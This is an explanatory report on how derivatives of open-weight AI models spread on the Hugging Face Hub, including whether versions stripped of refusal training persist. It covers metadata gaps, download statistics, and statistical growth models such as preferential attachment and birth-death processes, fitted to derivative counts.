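# How derivatives of open-weight AI models spread, and whether versions stripped of safeguards persist

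## Open-weight models, their derivatives and what can be counted

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. With the best-known chatbots, the weights stay on the developer's computers and users send requests over the internet, so the developer can watch for misuse, change the model or switch it off. A developer who publishes the weights can no longer do these things to downloaded copies. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can then use and modify the model outside the original developer's oversight.

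People who alter an open-weight model can also publish the result. An altered version is a derivative, the model it came from is its parent, and a published model with no recorded parent is a base model. The largest public site for sharing models is the Hugging Face Hub, where each model has its own page and folder of files, called a repository. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, collected records of 2,942,466 public models there in July 2026. Of these, 100,576 dated from 2022 and 1,145,805 from 2025. By late October, Hugging Face's own listing, *Models*, showed 3,192,960. Qwen, a group of base models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has more than 170,000 derivatives, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey.

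### Four ways to make a derivative

Fine-tuning means training a model further on new data, such as legal documents or the dialogue of a fictional character. This produces a complete model of the same size, with somewhat different weights.

An adapter modifies a model with less computation than retraining all of its weights. Training leaves the parent model's weights unchanged and fits a small set of extra numbers, which the user loads on top of them. The adapter is useless without a copy of the parent, so it can stay online and still be unusable to anyone who can't obtain the parent.

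A merge combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them, and needs no training. Quantization stores each weight with less precision, for example in 4 bits instead of the parent's 16. That cuts the file to roughly a quarter of its size and lets the model run on smaller machines. Quantization adds no new training, and the resulting model behaves much like its parent.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the parent links among 1.86 million models on the Hub. One family it shows is small enough to describe in full. The family consists of IBM's language model granite-3.1 and its 146 derivatives, and it spans five generations. The base model has eighteen children, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen quantizations. Sixteen of the eighteen have no children. The remaining 128 models all descend from the other two, both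 fine-tunes, and one of these has far more descendants than the other.

IBM's model has 18 direct derivatives and a family of 147, which are quite different measures of its influence. Nearly nine tenths of its derivatives come through two fine-tunes. One family chosen as an illustration can't show how common this pattern is, but Laufer and colleagues find that adapters and quantizations are generally far less likely than fine-tunes to have derivatives of their own.

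A merged model has several parents, so a family that contains one is not strictly a tree, and adding up every model's children across the Hub counts each merge more than once. Merges are much rarer than other kinds of derivative, which limits the overcount.

### Parent tags and dates

According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Model Cards*, the person who uploads a model enters its parent's name in the base_model field at the top of the model card, the text file that introduces each model. The Hub infers which of the four relations applies unless the uploader sets it by hand.

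The tag is optional, and nobody checks it. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found it on 568,496 of the 1,922,385 models that the Hub listed in August 2025, or 29.6%. The other 70% include original models, which have no parent to name, and derivatives whose makers didn't name one. The tag alone can't distinguish the two, so an undocumented derivative appears in the data as a base model. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) calls models whose origins and relationships are largely unknown "lost models".

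Some of the missing links can be recovered. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) gives examples of models that name their parent only in the model card and others that name it only in a configuration file, so a study that reads both will draw a different family tree from one that reads only the tag. The weights also carry traces of their origin. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) compared small samples of weights and picked the right parent for all thirteen derivatives in their test. They had only eight candidate parents to choose from, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work with three million.

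Wrong links are arguably worse than missing ones. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) covered more than 800,000 model cards and classed only about 40% as informative about the model's origin. Many of those named the root of the family and skipped the direct parent, and a manual check of 500 cards suggested that fewer than half of the informative ones got the parent right. If everyone in the granite family had named the root instead of the direct parent, IBM's model would appear to have 146 children instead of 18, and the two prolific fine-tunes would appear to have none. Careless labelling can therefore produce the pattern that needs explaining, in which one model has many descendants and many models have none. The estimate is from 2024 and concerns the text of the cards, but the same people fill in the tag. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026),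 which reports a strong concentration of descendants around a few models, notes that its graph depends on what uploaders disclose.

Creation dates are better, but the Hub only began to log them on 2 March 2022 and gave every older model that same date, as Laufer and colleagues note. The order in which those older models arrived is therefore lost. Each date is also that of the repository, not the weights, so old weights uploaded again under a new name look new.

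### Downloads and likes

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the Hub measures a model's downloads by counting every request for certain files in its repository, usually a small configuration file. The count includes requests from scripts as well as people. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automated tests repeatedly fetch OPT-125M, a small old model that hardly anyone uses.

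Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's internal logs, so they could count only one download per user per day. They also dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. For much of their analysis, they ignored downloads made more than a year after a model's creation because they judged that automated traffic dominates by then. This cutoff is reasonable for tracking changing tastes, but it discards any evidence that a model was still in use after its first year, which a study of persistence needs.

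Outsiders have to work with rougher numbers. The usual public download count covers only the last 30 days. There is also an all-time count, which should never fall, but a user who stored it daily reported on the company's forum, in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, that it sometimes dropped overnight.

Download thresholds are also hard to compare across datasets. In the cleaned logs, 851,000 of 1.88 million models had reached 200 downloads by August 2025. Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as summarised in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese business news article, put 85.6% of 2.96 million models below 200 lifetime downloads. That leaves about 426,000 with at least 200, half as many as in the cleaned logs a year earlier, even though the total number of models was larger. Presumably the two datasets count downloads differently. Use is extremely concentrated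 in both, and in the summer report 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads.

Users click "like" to show approval of a model. Likes accumulate over time, but only 7.7% of the models that Jewitt and colleagues listed had any. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with 967,002 repositories that were at least six months old and large enough to hold a real model. Requiring two likes left 66,909. Among those, the rank correlation between likes and downloads was 0.36, where 1 would mean that both ranked the models in the same order.

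A model can have more downloads than another but fewer likes. In the Hub's listing in late October 2026, the language model flint had about 14,000 downloads and 1,110 likes, while a quantized version by the company Unsloth had 178,000 downloads and 303 likes. One plausible explanation is that people often like the original but run the quantized version. Part of the gap in downloads may also come from how they are counted. The quantized version uses the GGUF format, in which each file counts separately, so someone who fetches a whole repository registers several downloads.

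### What leaves no record

A crawl of the Hub lists only the repositories that exist on the day of the crawl. If someone uploads a model in March and deletes it in May, a snapshot from July contains neither the model nor its download count. A survival rate calculated from a single snapshot is therefore meaningless, because every model in it has survived. Measuring deletion takes at least two snapshots, and even these miss any model uploaded and deleted between them, although the model cards of its derivatives sometimes still name it.

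The Hub also doesn't record what happens to a file after someone downloads it. That person may delete it the same day, keep it on a private disk for ten years, or post it on another site where thousands of others download it. Each case adds one to the Hub's download count. If someone uploads the same weights to the Hub under another name, they appear in the data as a new model, and only comparing the files would reveal the copy.

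### Refusal, and models without it

A language model that has only learned to predict text will continue a request for dangerous instructions as readily as a request for a recipe. Developers therefore add safety training. In the most common method, people rate the model's answers, and the model is trained further to give the kind of answers they rate highly. If they prefer a polite refusal to working instructions for making a poison, the model learns to refuse. Companies that run their own models usually add separate filters that check requests and answers, but those filters run on the company's computers and aren't included when someone downloads the model.

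Anyone who has a model's weights can remove the safeguards held in them. A safety-stripped model is a derivative whose maker deliberately removed its tendency to refuse. A producer is an account that makes such models, and a redistributor is one that repackages other people's, usually by quantizing them. Safety-stripped models are not hard to find. In late October 2026, four of the thirty models on the first page of the Hub's trending list had "uncensored" or an equivalent in their names.

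### Three senses of persistence

Whether models stripped of safeguards persist depends on whether we mean the repository, the weights or the type of model. A repository persists as long as its page stays online. The weights persist as long as somebody can still get a copy, under any name and from any site. The type persists as long as people keep making new examples, even if the old ones disappear.

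A repository, its weights, their use and the type of model can easily disappear at different times. If the Hub deletes a page, the repository is gone, but the weights may survive in private copies or a re-upload. When a better base model appears, users may stop using every stripped version of the old one, even though those pages stay online, and the type continues in stripped versions of the new model.

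A model can lose its users without being deleted. Most models are active for only weeks, but a repository without visitors normally stays online, and anyone can download it years later. A repository can also disappear at the height of its popularity, after thousands of people have saved the files. Neither download curves, which measure attention, nor deletion records, which cover only repositories, can establish whether the weights are still obtainable. A forgotten model that remains available may matter more for harm than its download count suggests, since harm takes only one person who wants the model.

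### Two questions that evidence could answer

The first question is how model families grow. Under preferential attachment, a model's chance of being the parent of the next derivative is proportional to the number of derivatives it already has. Testing this requires dated parent links and a comparison of models of similar age and quality, to see whether those with twice as many derivatives gain new ones twice as fast. Finding comparable models is hard, and without them the test can mislead, because a very good model from a famous laboratory would attract derivatives from its first day and keep attracting them even if nobody cared what others had chosen. Either process could produce a few models with many derivatives and many with none, so data from a single date can't distinguish between them.

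The second question, whether stripped models persist, requires comparing them with ordinary derivatives of the same parent, made by the same method in the same month. The comparison a year later should cover what share of each group is still online, what share still draws downloads, and how many of the models that have gone can still be obtained elsewhere. It also matters whether new stripped models continue to appear for each new base model, and whether they do so at a steady or a falling rate. These measures could give different answers, since stripped models could lose users as fast as everything else on the Hub while new ones keep appearing at a steady rate.

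## Growth processes that produce a few giants and many small families

Since the 1920s, statisticians have tried to explain why so many populations consist of a few very large groups and many small ones. Most of their explanations assume that items arrive one at a time, and that each randomly starts a new group or joins an existing one, with odds set by a rule.

On the Hub, the item is a newly published model. Such a rule could explain either the size of whole families or the number of direct derivatives a model has (its child count). These two measures can behave very differently under the same rule, so it matters which one a dataset contains.

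### Families that grow in proportion to their size

The oldest rule comes from biology. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evolution*, Yule (1925) wanted to explain why a large share of genera contain a single species while a few contain a hundred or more. He assumed that each species produces new species of the same genus at a constant rate s, each genus produces new genera at a constant rate g, and nothing dies out.

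Suppose that many genera start at the same moment with one species each. After a time t, the average genus has e^(st) species, so the average doubles at regular intervals. Individual genera vary by chance, and the share with exactly n species is

e^(−st) × (1 − e^(−st))^(n−1).

After one doubling period, half of the genera still have one species, a quarter have two and an eighth have three. A group of genera that are all the same age has practically no very large ones.

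A few giant genera and many small ones appear when genera of different ages are mixed. The number of genera grows exponentially at rate g, so most genera are young, and the share older than x is e^(−gx). A genus whose species multiply at rate s takes about ln(n)/s to reach n species. The share of genera that old is n^(−g/s), so the share with exactly n species follows a power law, falling as n^(−(1 + g/s)). Yule first found this by the same shortcut, which he called "exceedingly crude", and then derived it properly. For one family of beetles he estimated s/g at 1.925, which gives an exponent of 1.52.

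His data had fewer giants than the power law predicts, which he attributed to the young age of his four groups of species. They had been through only about four to six doublings, too few for the expected number of giants to develop. The Hub's population is also young, so a shortage of giant families there wouldn't refute the growth process.

In *On a class of skew distribution functions*, Simon (1955) saw the same shape in the frequencies of words in prose and in the number of papers per scientist. He conjectured that the only thing such different populations could share was the structure of their underlying probability mechanisms. In his model, items arrive one at a time. Each new item starts a new family with probability p. Otherwise it joins an existing family, chosen with probability proportional to that family's size.

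The exponent follows in a few lines from the rate equation that Holehouse, Redner and colleagues (2025), in *A generative model of function growth explains hidden self-similarities*, give for this rule. Let N be the number of items so far and a(k)N the number of families of size k. Those families together hold k a(k)N of the N items, so the next arrival enlarges one of them with probability (1 − p) k a(k). If the proportions are to stay constant as N grows, then

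a(1) = p − (1 − p) a(1), and

a(k) = (1 − p) × [(k − 1) a(k − 1) − k a(k)] for k above 1.

The first equation gives a(1) = p/(2 − p). There are pN families in all, so the share with a single member is 1/(2 − p), which is always more than half. The second equation rearranges to

a(k)/a(k − 1) = (k − 1)/(k + c), where c = 1/(1 − p).

For large k this ratio is close to 1 − (1 + c)/k, and a sequence that shrinks like this falls as k to the power −(1 + c). The exponent is therefore 1 + 1/(1 − p), which is never below 2 because p can't be negative. If one new item in ten founds a family, the exponent is 2.11, and of every 1,000 families about 526 have one member, 169 have two and 82 have three.

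Testing this prediction requires knowing p, the share of new models that are base models, which is uncertain on the Hub because only 29.6% of models had a parent tag in August 2025. If every untagged model is a base model, p is 0.704 and the predicted exponent is 4.4. If half of the untagged models are derivatives, p falls to 0.352 and the exponent to 2.5. Missing tags also break up the measured families, so they distort both the prediction and the family sizes it is compared with.

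The rule also gives the first family a large advantage. *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (Dodds, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2016) showed that the first family ends up larger than the power law predicts, by a factor proportional to 1/p. The paper also found that the expected wait for a new family's second member is infinite, because some families wait extremely long, even though half get one fairly soon. If p is 0.1, for example, a family founded when there are a million models has an even chance of gaining a second member by the time there are about 2.2 million. A late family overtaking the first by a wide margin would be strong evidence against the rule.

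Yule's exponent can fall below 2, unlike Simon's. When g is larger than s, the two formulas are identical, because the whole population grows at rate g and existing families supply a share s/g of the new items, so 1 − p equals s/g. When s is larger than g, old families grow faster than new ones appear, so the share of arrivals that found families keeps falling, whereas Simon's process keeps that share constant at p. A measured exponent of 1.5 would therefore rule out a constant p but not Yule's process.

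Neither rule requires anyone to prefer a popular model. Suppose developers choose the parent of each new derivative at random, with all existing models equally likely. A family with 1,000 members is then a thousand times as likely to gain the new derivative as a family with one, because it contains a thousand times as many possible parents. Family sizes follow Simon's power law even though nobody considered popularity. Evidence that developers copy popular choices therefore has to come from the number of direct derivatives each model has, since these counts have no heavy tail when parents are chosen at random.

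### Parents that attract in proportion to their children

Barabási and Albert (1999), in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, tried to explain the links between web pages, among other networks, with a model in which popular nodes attract more links. Each new node arrives with m links and attaches them to existing nodes, with probability proportional to the number of links k that a node already has. *The shortest path to complex networks* credits Derek de Solla Price with applying a version of this idea to networks in 1976, and Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Re-inventing Willis*, trace a long series of reinventions back to Yule.

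After t steps there are mt links, which have 2mt ends. A node with k links has a share k/(2mt) of the ends, so it gains links at the rate k/(2t). If it arrived at step i, it has m × √(t/i) links on average by step t. A node that arrived when the network was a hundredth of its present size therefore has ten times as many links as a newcomer. A typical node has more than k links only if it arrived before step m²t/k², as a share m²/k² of all nodes did. The share with exactly k links is then 2m²/k³, a power law with exponent 3 whatever the value of m.

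Barabási and Albert also tested two variants of their model, one without preference and one without growth. When new nodes chose their targets uniformly at random, the tail became exponential and no giants formed. When the number of nodes stayed fixed, a power law appeared at first, but links accumulated until every node was connected to every other. Their model therefore needs both growth and preference, but testing only two alternatives can't establish that real networks with a power law have both. The exponents they measured in real networks also ranged from 2.1 for the web to about 4 for a power grid, while the basic model always gives 3.

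Adding a constant to the rule makes the exponent adjustable. The original rule counts a node's links to its own parents towards its popularity, so every node starts above zero. If only children counted, a model without any would never get its first. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* points out that real nodes with no links can still be discovered. The usual remedy is to make a model's probability of gaining a child proportional to k + a, where k is the number of children it already has and the constant a acts like a number of imaginary children that every model starts with.

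Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Samukhin solved this version exactly in *Structure of Growing Networks* (2000). If each new model has one parent, then after t arrivals the k's add up to about t and the a's to a × t, so a given model gains the next child with probability (k + a)/((1 + a)t). For a model that arrived at step i, k + a grows on average as (t/i) to the power 1/(1 + a). By the same argument from ages as before, the distribution of k has exponent 2 + a. In their solution, the share of models with no children is (1 + a)/(1 + 2a).

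| Constant a | Exponent of the tail | Models with no children |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 75% |
| 1 | 3 | 67% |
| 4 | 6 | 56% |
| Parents chosen uniformly | no power law | 50% |

One constant determines both columns, so the rule is easier to refute than it would be from a fitted exponent alone. For example, a population with an exponent of 3 and 95% of its models childless doesn't fit. If some new models are base models and only a fraction r have a parent, the exponent becomes 2 + a/r and the childless share becomes (r + a)/(r + a + ra). With r = 0.3 and a = 0.1, the exponent is 2.33 and the childless share is 93%.

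A more demanding test compares models of the same age. Dorogovtsev and colleagues found that child counts within a single cohort have an exponential tail, and that the power law comes from pooling cohorts, as in Yule's process. If a is 1, models that arrived when the population was a hundredth of its present size have nine children each on average, and only about one in 13,000 has ninety or more. A smaller a makes the cohort more uneven but leaves the tail exponential. If models published in the same month average two or three children but a few already have thousands, age and accumulated popularity aren't enough to explain the giants.

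### Attachment that is slower or faster than proportional

Exact proportionality is a strong assumption. A model with twice as many derivatives might attract new ones only 1.7 times as fast, perhaps because some users look for something less familiar. In *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks* (2000), Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz analyzed the case where a site's chance of attracting a new link is proportional to k to the power γ. Each new site in their model links to one earlier site. A site's k counts this outgoing link and all incoming ones, so k is its number of children plus one.

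With γ at 0, popularity has no effect, and sites with k + 1 links are half as common as sites with k links. With γ between 0 and 1, the distribution is a stretched exponential, which falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential but eventually faster than any power law. With γ at 1, the share of sites with k links is 4/(k(k + 1)(k + 2)), which for large k approaches a power law with exponent 3. With γ above 1, a single site is eventually linked to nearly all the others, and with γ above 2, there is a chance that every site ever added links to the first one.

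These cases differ most in the size of the largest item. Among a million sites, the most popular gets around 20 links under uniform choice, on the order of 1,000 under proportional attachment, and eventually nearly all the links if attachment grows faster than proportionally. Even the whole Qwen group, with more than 170,000 derivatives on a platform of about three million models, is far from having nearly everything.

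But "eventually" can be a very long time. *Scale-free networks as preasymptotic regimes of superlinear preferential attachment* (Krapivsky and Krioukov, 2008) showed that networks with faster-than-proportional attachment pass through a vast intermediate stage. During that stage, a model of this growth that also includes other strong constraints on the network's structure can reproduce a real network with an apparent power law.

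Attachment that is slightly slower than proportional is also hard to recognise. Krapivsky and colleagues found that the distribution for k up to 1,000 hardly changes as γ varies between about 0.8 and 1. They applied their formulas to 783,339 scientific papers, the most cited of which had 8,904 citations. They estimated that this maximum was compatible with both γ of about 0.86 and a power law with an exponent of about 2.5.

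Measuring growth directly is a better way to estimate γ than using the final distribution. Anyone with dated parent links can record each model's child count at the start of a month, count the children it gains that month, and plot the gains against the starting counts on logarithmic scales. The slope for models with many children is an estimate of γ. This requires good dates, but not a large range of sizes or an old population.

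### Models that are simply better

In all these processes, models that arrive at the same time have equal prospects. Bianconi and Barabási (2001), in *Competition and multiscaling in evolving networks*, objected that some web pages, actors and research papers quickly overtake much older competitors. They gave each node a fixed fitness η, drawn at random on arrival, and made its chance of gaining the next link proportional to η × k, where k is the number of links it already has.

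Links still accumulate as a power of time, but the exponent now depends on the node's fitness. At step t, a node of fitness η that arrived at step i has m × (t/i)^(η/C) links, where C is a constant set by the mix of fitnesses. If fitnesses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, C is 1.255, so the exponent is about 0.80 for a node of fitness 1 and about 0.40 for a node of fitness 0.5.

If a mediocre model with fitness 0.5 arrives first and an excellent one with fitness 1 arrives hundredth, then by this formula they draw level when the population reaches 10,000, and the excellent one leads from then on. Under Simon's rule or that of Barabási and Albert, the later model could overtake the first only by luck, and this would become rarer as the early lead grew.

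When fitnesses are evenly spread, the tail has an exponent of about 2.255, slightly modified by a logarithmic factor, but other distributions of fitness give different results. A second paper by Bianconi and Barabási, *Bose-Einstein condensation in complex networks*, identifies three regimes, in which the first arrivals dominate, the fittest grow richest, or a single winner takes a large share of all links. The fitness model can therefore match a very wide range of data. This is a weakness because fitness isn't directly observable, and if it is estimated only from an AI model's eventual success, it can't explain that success.

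To avoid this circularity, Bianconi and Barabási proposed estimating each item's fitness from its growth curve, then using those estimates to predict the distribution of links across the whole population. That prediction can be checked against the data. A model's benchmark score or its developer's earlier record would be a better basis for estimating fitness, since neither depends on the derivatives. Bianconi and Barabási also assume that fitness never changes, which is hard to defend for AI models because interest in most of them fades as newer ones appear.

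### Families that die out and types that don't

In the processes described so far, items never disappear. In a birth-death process, each item produces new items at a rate b and disappears at a rate d. On the Hub, a birth might be a quantized copy of a stripped model, and a death might be the deletion of a repository or the point at which people stop using it. The value of d depends on which of these counts as a death.

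An item lasts 1/d months on average and produces b new items in each of them, so its reproduction number is b/d. If that is below 1, every line dies out in the end. Let S(t) be the chance that a line founded by one item still has a living member after a time t. In a first short interval h, the founder dies with probability dh or produces a second item with probability bh. With two items, the line survives if at least one of them founds a surviving line, and the chance of that is 2S − S². Putting these cases together gives

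dS/dt = −(d − b)S − bS²,

where the dS/dt on the left is the rate of change of S. The solution is

S(t) = (d − b)/(d × e^((d−b)t) − b).

If b is 0.4 per month and d is 0.5 per month, both invented for illustration, the reproduction number is 0.8. About 8% of lines then last at least a year, 2% last at least two years, and 0.05% last at least five. If the two rates were swapped, a line would have a 20% chance of never dying out.

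Now let new lines keep arriving from outside, at a rate u per month. For stripped models this could mean that somebody removes the safeguards from a newly released base model. If M is the average number of stripped models present, it gains u from outside and bM from births each month and loses dM to deaths. Gains and losses balance when

M = u/(d − b).

With 20 new lines a month, M is 20/0.1, or 200. Each month about 20 models arrive from outside, the existing ones produce 80 more, and 100 disappear. After a year, fewer than one of the original 200 models is expected to remain, and more than nine in ten of the lines founded at the start have died out. There are still about 200 stripped models, so the type can persist indefinitely even though every line eventually dies out.

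By the same formula, halving arrivals would halve the number to 100. Raising the death rate d by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.6, would have the same effect, because b is so close to d that this small increase doubles the gap between them. If arrivals stopped completely, the number would halve about every seven months. If d fell below b, the population would have no stable size and would keep growing for as long as those rates lasted.

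An average can mislead when arrivals are rare. With one new line every ten months and the same b and d, the average M is 1, but about two thirds of the time there is no living example. The type disappears and returns repeatedly, so whether a survey finds it depends on when the survey is done.

The same balance determines how large the lines are. In a steady state, as many lines grow from k members to k + 1 as shrink from k + 1 to k, so b × k × F(k) equals d × (k + 1) × F(k + 1), where F(k) is the number of lines with k members. F(k) is therefore proportional to (b/d)^k / k. In the example, there are about 80 living lines, 40 of them with one member, 16 with two and eight or nine with three, and lines of 100 are practically impossible. When b/d is very close to 1, the factor (b/d)^k hardly matters until k is large. When b/d is 0.99, the distribution looks like a power law with an exponent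 of 1 up to several dozen members, even though every line will eventually die out.

A true power-law tail requires families that grow on average. If b exceeds d and the rate at which new families appear grows as e^(gt), Yule's argument applies with b − d in place of s, and the exponent is 1 + g/(b − d). If surviving families double in size every six months, the exponent is 1.5 when the founding rate doubles every twelve months and 3 when it doubles every three. Dated records would provide both doubling times, so the exponent could be predicted without fitting it to the tail.

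### Why the tails look alike

Most of these power laws arise in the same way. A family's expected growth is proportional to its size, so its size rises exponentially with age, at least if time is measured on a suitable scale. On that scale, the number of families falls exponentially with age. Together these give a power law whose exponent depends only on the ratio of the two rates. The calculation is the same whether growth is proportional because users copy one another, because big families have more members to build on, or because sizes fluctuate by random percentages.

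The general form of this assumption is named after the French economist Robert Gibrat. *Power-Law Distributions, the H-Index, and Google Scholar (GS) Citations* (Bensman, Daugherty and colleagues, 2014) quotes a version from a later book by Ijiri and Simon, in which an item's expected percentage growth doesn't depend on its current size. A firm with ten employees and one with ten thousand are equally likely to grow by 5%. Preferential attachment satisfies this for large k, but so do processes in which nobody chooses by popularity.

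*Empirical Tests of Zipf's law Mechanism In Open Source Linux Distribution* (Maillart, Sornette and colleagues, 2008) tested proportional random growth on software, examining both the growth itself and the final distribution. Debian is a version of the Linux operating system made up of thousands of packages, many of which need others to run. For each package, Maillart and colleagues counted how many others call on it, a number C that resembles a child count. Across four releases between 2002 and 2007, the share of packages with more than C such links fell roughly as 1/C over four orders of magnitude, which is an exponent of 2 in the terms used above.

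They then followed individual packages from one release to the next. Between August 2007 and May 2008, a package gained on average about 9% of its existing links plus a small constant, and the spread of the gains was also proportional to the number of existing links. Over 66 intervals of different lengths, average growth rose in proportion to the elapsed time and the spread in proportion to the square root of that time, as random growth predicts. The distribution of links had a thinner tail among newly added packages than among all packages, so most of the largest packages had become that large after they were added. Many packages also came and went. At one release, 2,983 appeared while 885 disappeared, merged or changed names.

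This is much better evidence than a straight line on a logarithmic plot, because each of these results could have turned out differently. Maillart and colleagues attribute the largest packages more to accumulated random ups and downs than to any systematic advantage of size. The tests establish how packages grow, but not why. A package useful to many kinds of program would also gain links in proportion to those it already has, since its existing links reflect that usefulness.

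Pang and Maslov (2013), in *Universal distribution of component frequencies in biological and technological systems*, favour that second explanation. They used installation records from more than two million computers running Ubuntu, another version of Linux. A package tended to be installed on more computers when more packages depended on it, directly or through others (rank correlation 0.47). They concluded that a package's popularity mainly reflects the breadth of its function.

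Their mathematical model is more relevant to derivatives of AI models than that conclusion. Each new component depends on a few existing ones picked at random, with no preference for popular or useful ones. The number of components that depend on a given one, directly or indirectly, still has a power-law tail. When each component has two dependencies, the exponent is 1.5, close to what they observed in Linux. In this model, the components with broad functions are mostly those that arrived early. Random choice produces a few giants when indirect descendants are counted, and the same happens with families of AI models.

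*Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) remarks that researchers often take a power law in a network as evidence of preferential attachment.

*Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* adds that networks grown in this way differ markedly from random networks with the same power law, so features other than the tail can help tell them apart.

Long before anyone studied the web, statisticians found that different processes can produce the same distribution. Bensman and colleagues recount how Greenwood and Yule, in 1920, explained why a few women in British munitions factories had most of the accidents by assuming that each worker had a constant accident rate and that the rates varied between workers. Three years later, Eggenberger and Pólya described smallpox deaths with a process in which each event makes further events more likely. Both pairs derived the negative binomial distribution. In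 1943, the mathematician William Feller pointed out that someone who finds this distribution can't tell which process produced it. He called the effect of fixed differences "apparent contagion".

The problem is harder for derivatives, because even a complete set of dates may not resolve it. Each model could have a fixed quality on arrival, and its chance of gaining a child could depend on that quality and its age, but not on how many children it already has. If the qualities follow a gamma distribution, a common skewed curve, and the effect of age has the right form, each model's dated record of children has exactly the same probabilities as under attachment proportional to k + a. Models with twice as many children will gain new ones about twice as fast, because having many children is a sign of high quality. The monthly plot of gains against child counts would have a slope of 1 in both cases.

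Separating the two explanations requires information beyond the record of births. A measure of quality that predates the derivatives would help, as would comparing copies of the same weights, which people sometimes upload to the Hub under different names. If two copies start with different numbers of derivatives by chance, and the one that is ahead keeps gaining faster, the weights can't be the cause. The reputation of the accounts that posted them still could be, so the best comparison would be between copies posted by equally obscure accounts.

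## The distribution of derivatives across 685,139 models

In April 2026, Xiaoting Wei and three colleagues at Nanjing University published *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, which fits a power law to the child counts of 685,139 models on the Hugging Face Hub. The fitted exponent is 1.92, but proportional attachment can't produce a stable exponent below 2. The gap is small enough that the way they built the network and fitted the curve could account for much of it.

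### How the network was built

Wei and colleagues collected the Hub's records of 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026 and looked for each model's parent in its tags. If the tags listed no parent, they checked three other fields, including one from the adapter's configuration file. This gave 750,495 models with a usable link. They dropped links from a model to itself and links with a known parent but no known derivation method, which left 685,139 models and 682,785 links. Each link runs from child to parent, so a model's child count is the number of links pointing to it. The Hub's other 1.87 million models don't appear in the network.

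The network contains 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tunes, 124,908 quantizations, 14,455 merges and 61,386 "base models". These add up to 714,428, which is 29,289 more than the number of models. The paper also reports 29,286 models that have both a parent and children, so "base model" probably means any model with children, which would count these models twice. If so, about 32,100 models have no parent, 61,386 have at least one child, and the other 91% of the network has no children.

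Merges make up only 2% of the network, but they largely determine which models are connected. The network consists of 29,362 separate pieces, the largest of which has 299,490 models, or 43.70% of the total. This piece contains several unrelated families. It includes BERT and GPT-2, early language models from Google and OpenAI, as well as Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B, and none of these derives from another. If every model had at most one parent, each piece would be one base model and its descendants. A model with parents in two families joins them, as Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B does by combining a Qwen language model with an image model from Google. The largest piece has 24,531 more links than the minimum needed to connect its models, while all the other pieces together have 2,477 extra links. The 43.70% therefore mostly reflects how far merging has connected separate families, rather than how many models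 depend on a few base models.

### An exponent that can't hold at every size

The fit covers only models with at least five children. Among these, the share with k children falls roughly as k to the power −1.92. The largest gap between the fitted and actual cumulative shares (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance) is 0.0198, or about two percentage points.

A power law with an exponent of 2 or less has an infinite average, because rare, very large values contribute more and more to the sum as the range is extended. But the average child count in this network is about one, since each model adds about one link to a parent. The distribution must therefore fall more steeply above some child count, and no process that adds a constant number of links per model can settle into an exponent of 1.92 at all sizes. That estimate describes a limited range of child counts on one date.

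An earlier count by Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, also found extreme concentration, with 52 of 4,121 base models accounting for 80% of all fine-tunes. They identified fine-tunes by tags and names, and left out GPT-2 and the BERT models because the Hub doesn't have their real release dates. By a rough calculation, a power law with an exponent of 1.92 would typically give the top 52 about 60%. One exceptionally popular model could raise that to 80%, so the count is compatible with the fit but only weakly supports it.

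Other kinds of reuse are similarly uneven. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) looked at which models people used in Spaces, the Hub's demonstration apps, in October 2023. At least half of the models in use appeared in only one app, while Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, appeared in 1,747. The paper describes activity on the Hub as following Pareto distributions, or power laws, though a distribution can be extremely uneven without being a power law.

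### How to test for a power law

The most common alternative to a power law is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Over a limited range, it can look almost as straight on a logarithmic plot as a power law does. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) set out what has become the usual procedure for telling such curves apart. The paper applied it to 24 datasets that people had thought followed power laws, and ruled out a power law for some of them.

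The procedure begins by finding, for each possible minimum, the exponent that makes the data most probable. To a good approximation, this is

1 + 1/(average of ln(k/(k_min − 0.5))),

where the average is over all models with at least k_min children. It then picks the minimum with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. With a minimum of 5, an exponent of 1.92 means that the geometric mean of the child counts in the tail is about 13.3. If the exponent were exactly 2, it would be about 12.2. The result that seems to conflict with the theory comes down to about one child per model.

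This calculation always returns an exponent, even for data that don't follow a power law. *SynCo* (2026), a paper on generating artificial networks, notes that minimising the distance isn't enough. A further test draws many artificial datasets, often 1,000, from the fitted power law and fits each in the same way. If fewer than 10% of them lie as far from their own fitted curves as the real data do, the power law is rejected.

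A power law that passes may still fit worse than another distribution. The last step compares how probable the data are under the power law and under each alternative, using the same tail for both, and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

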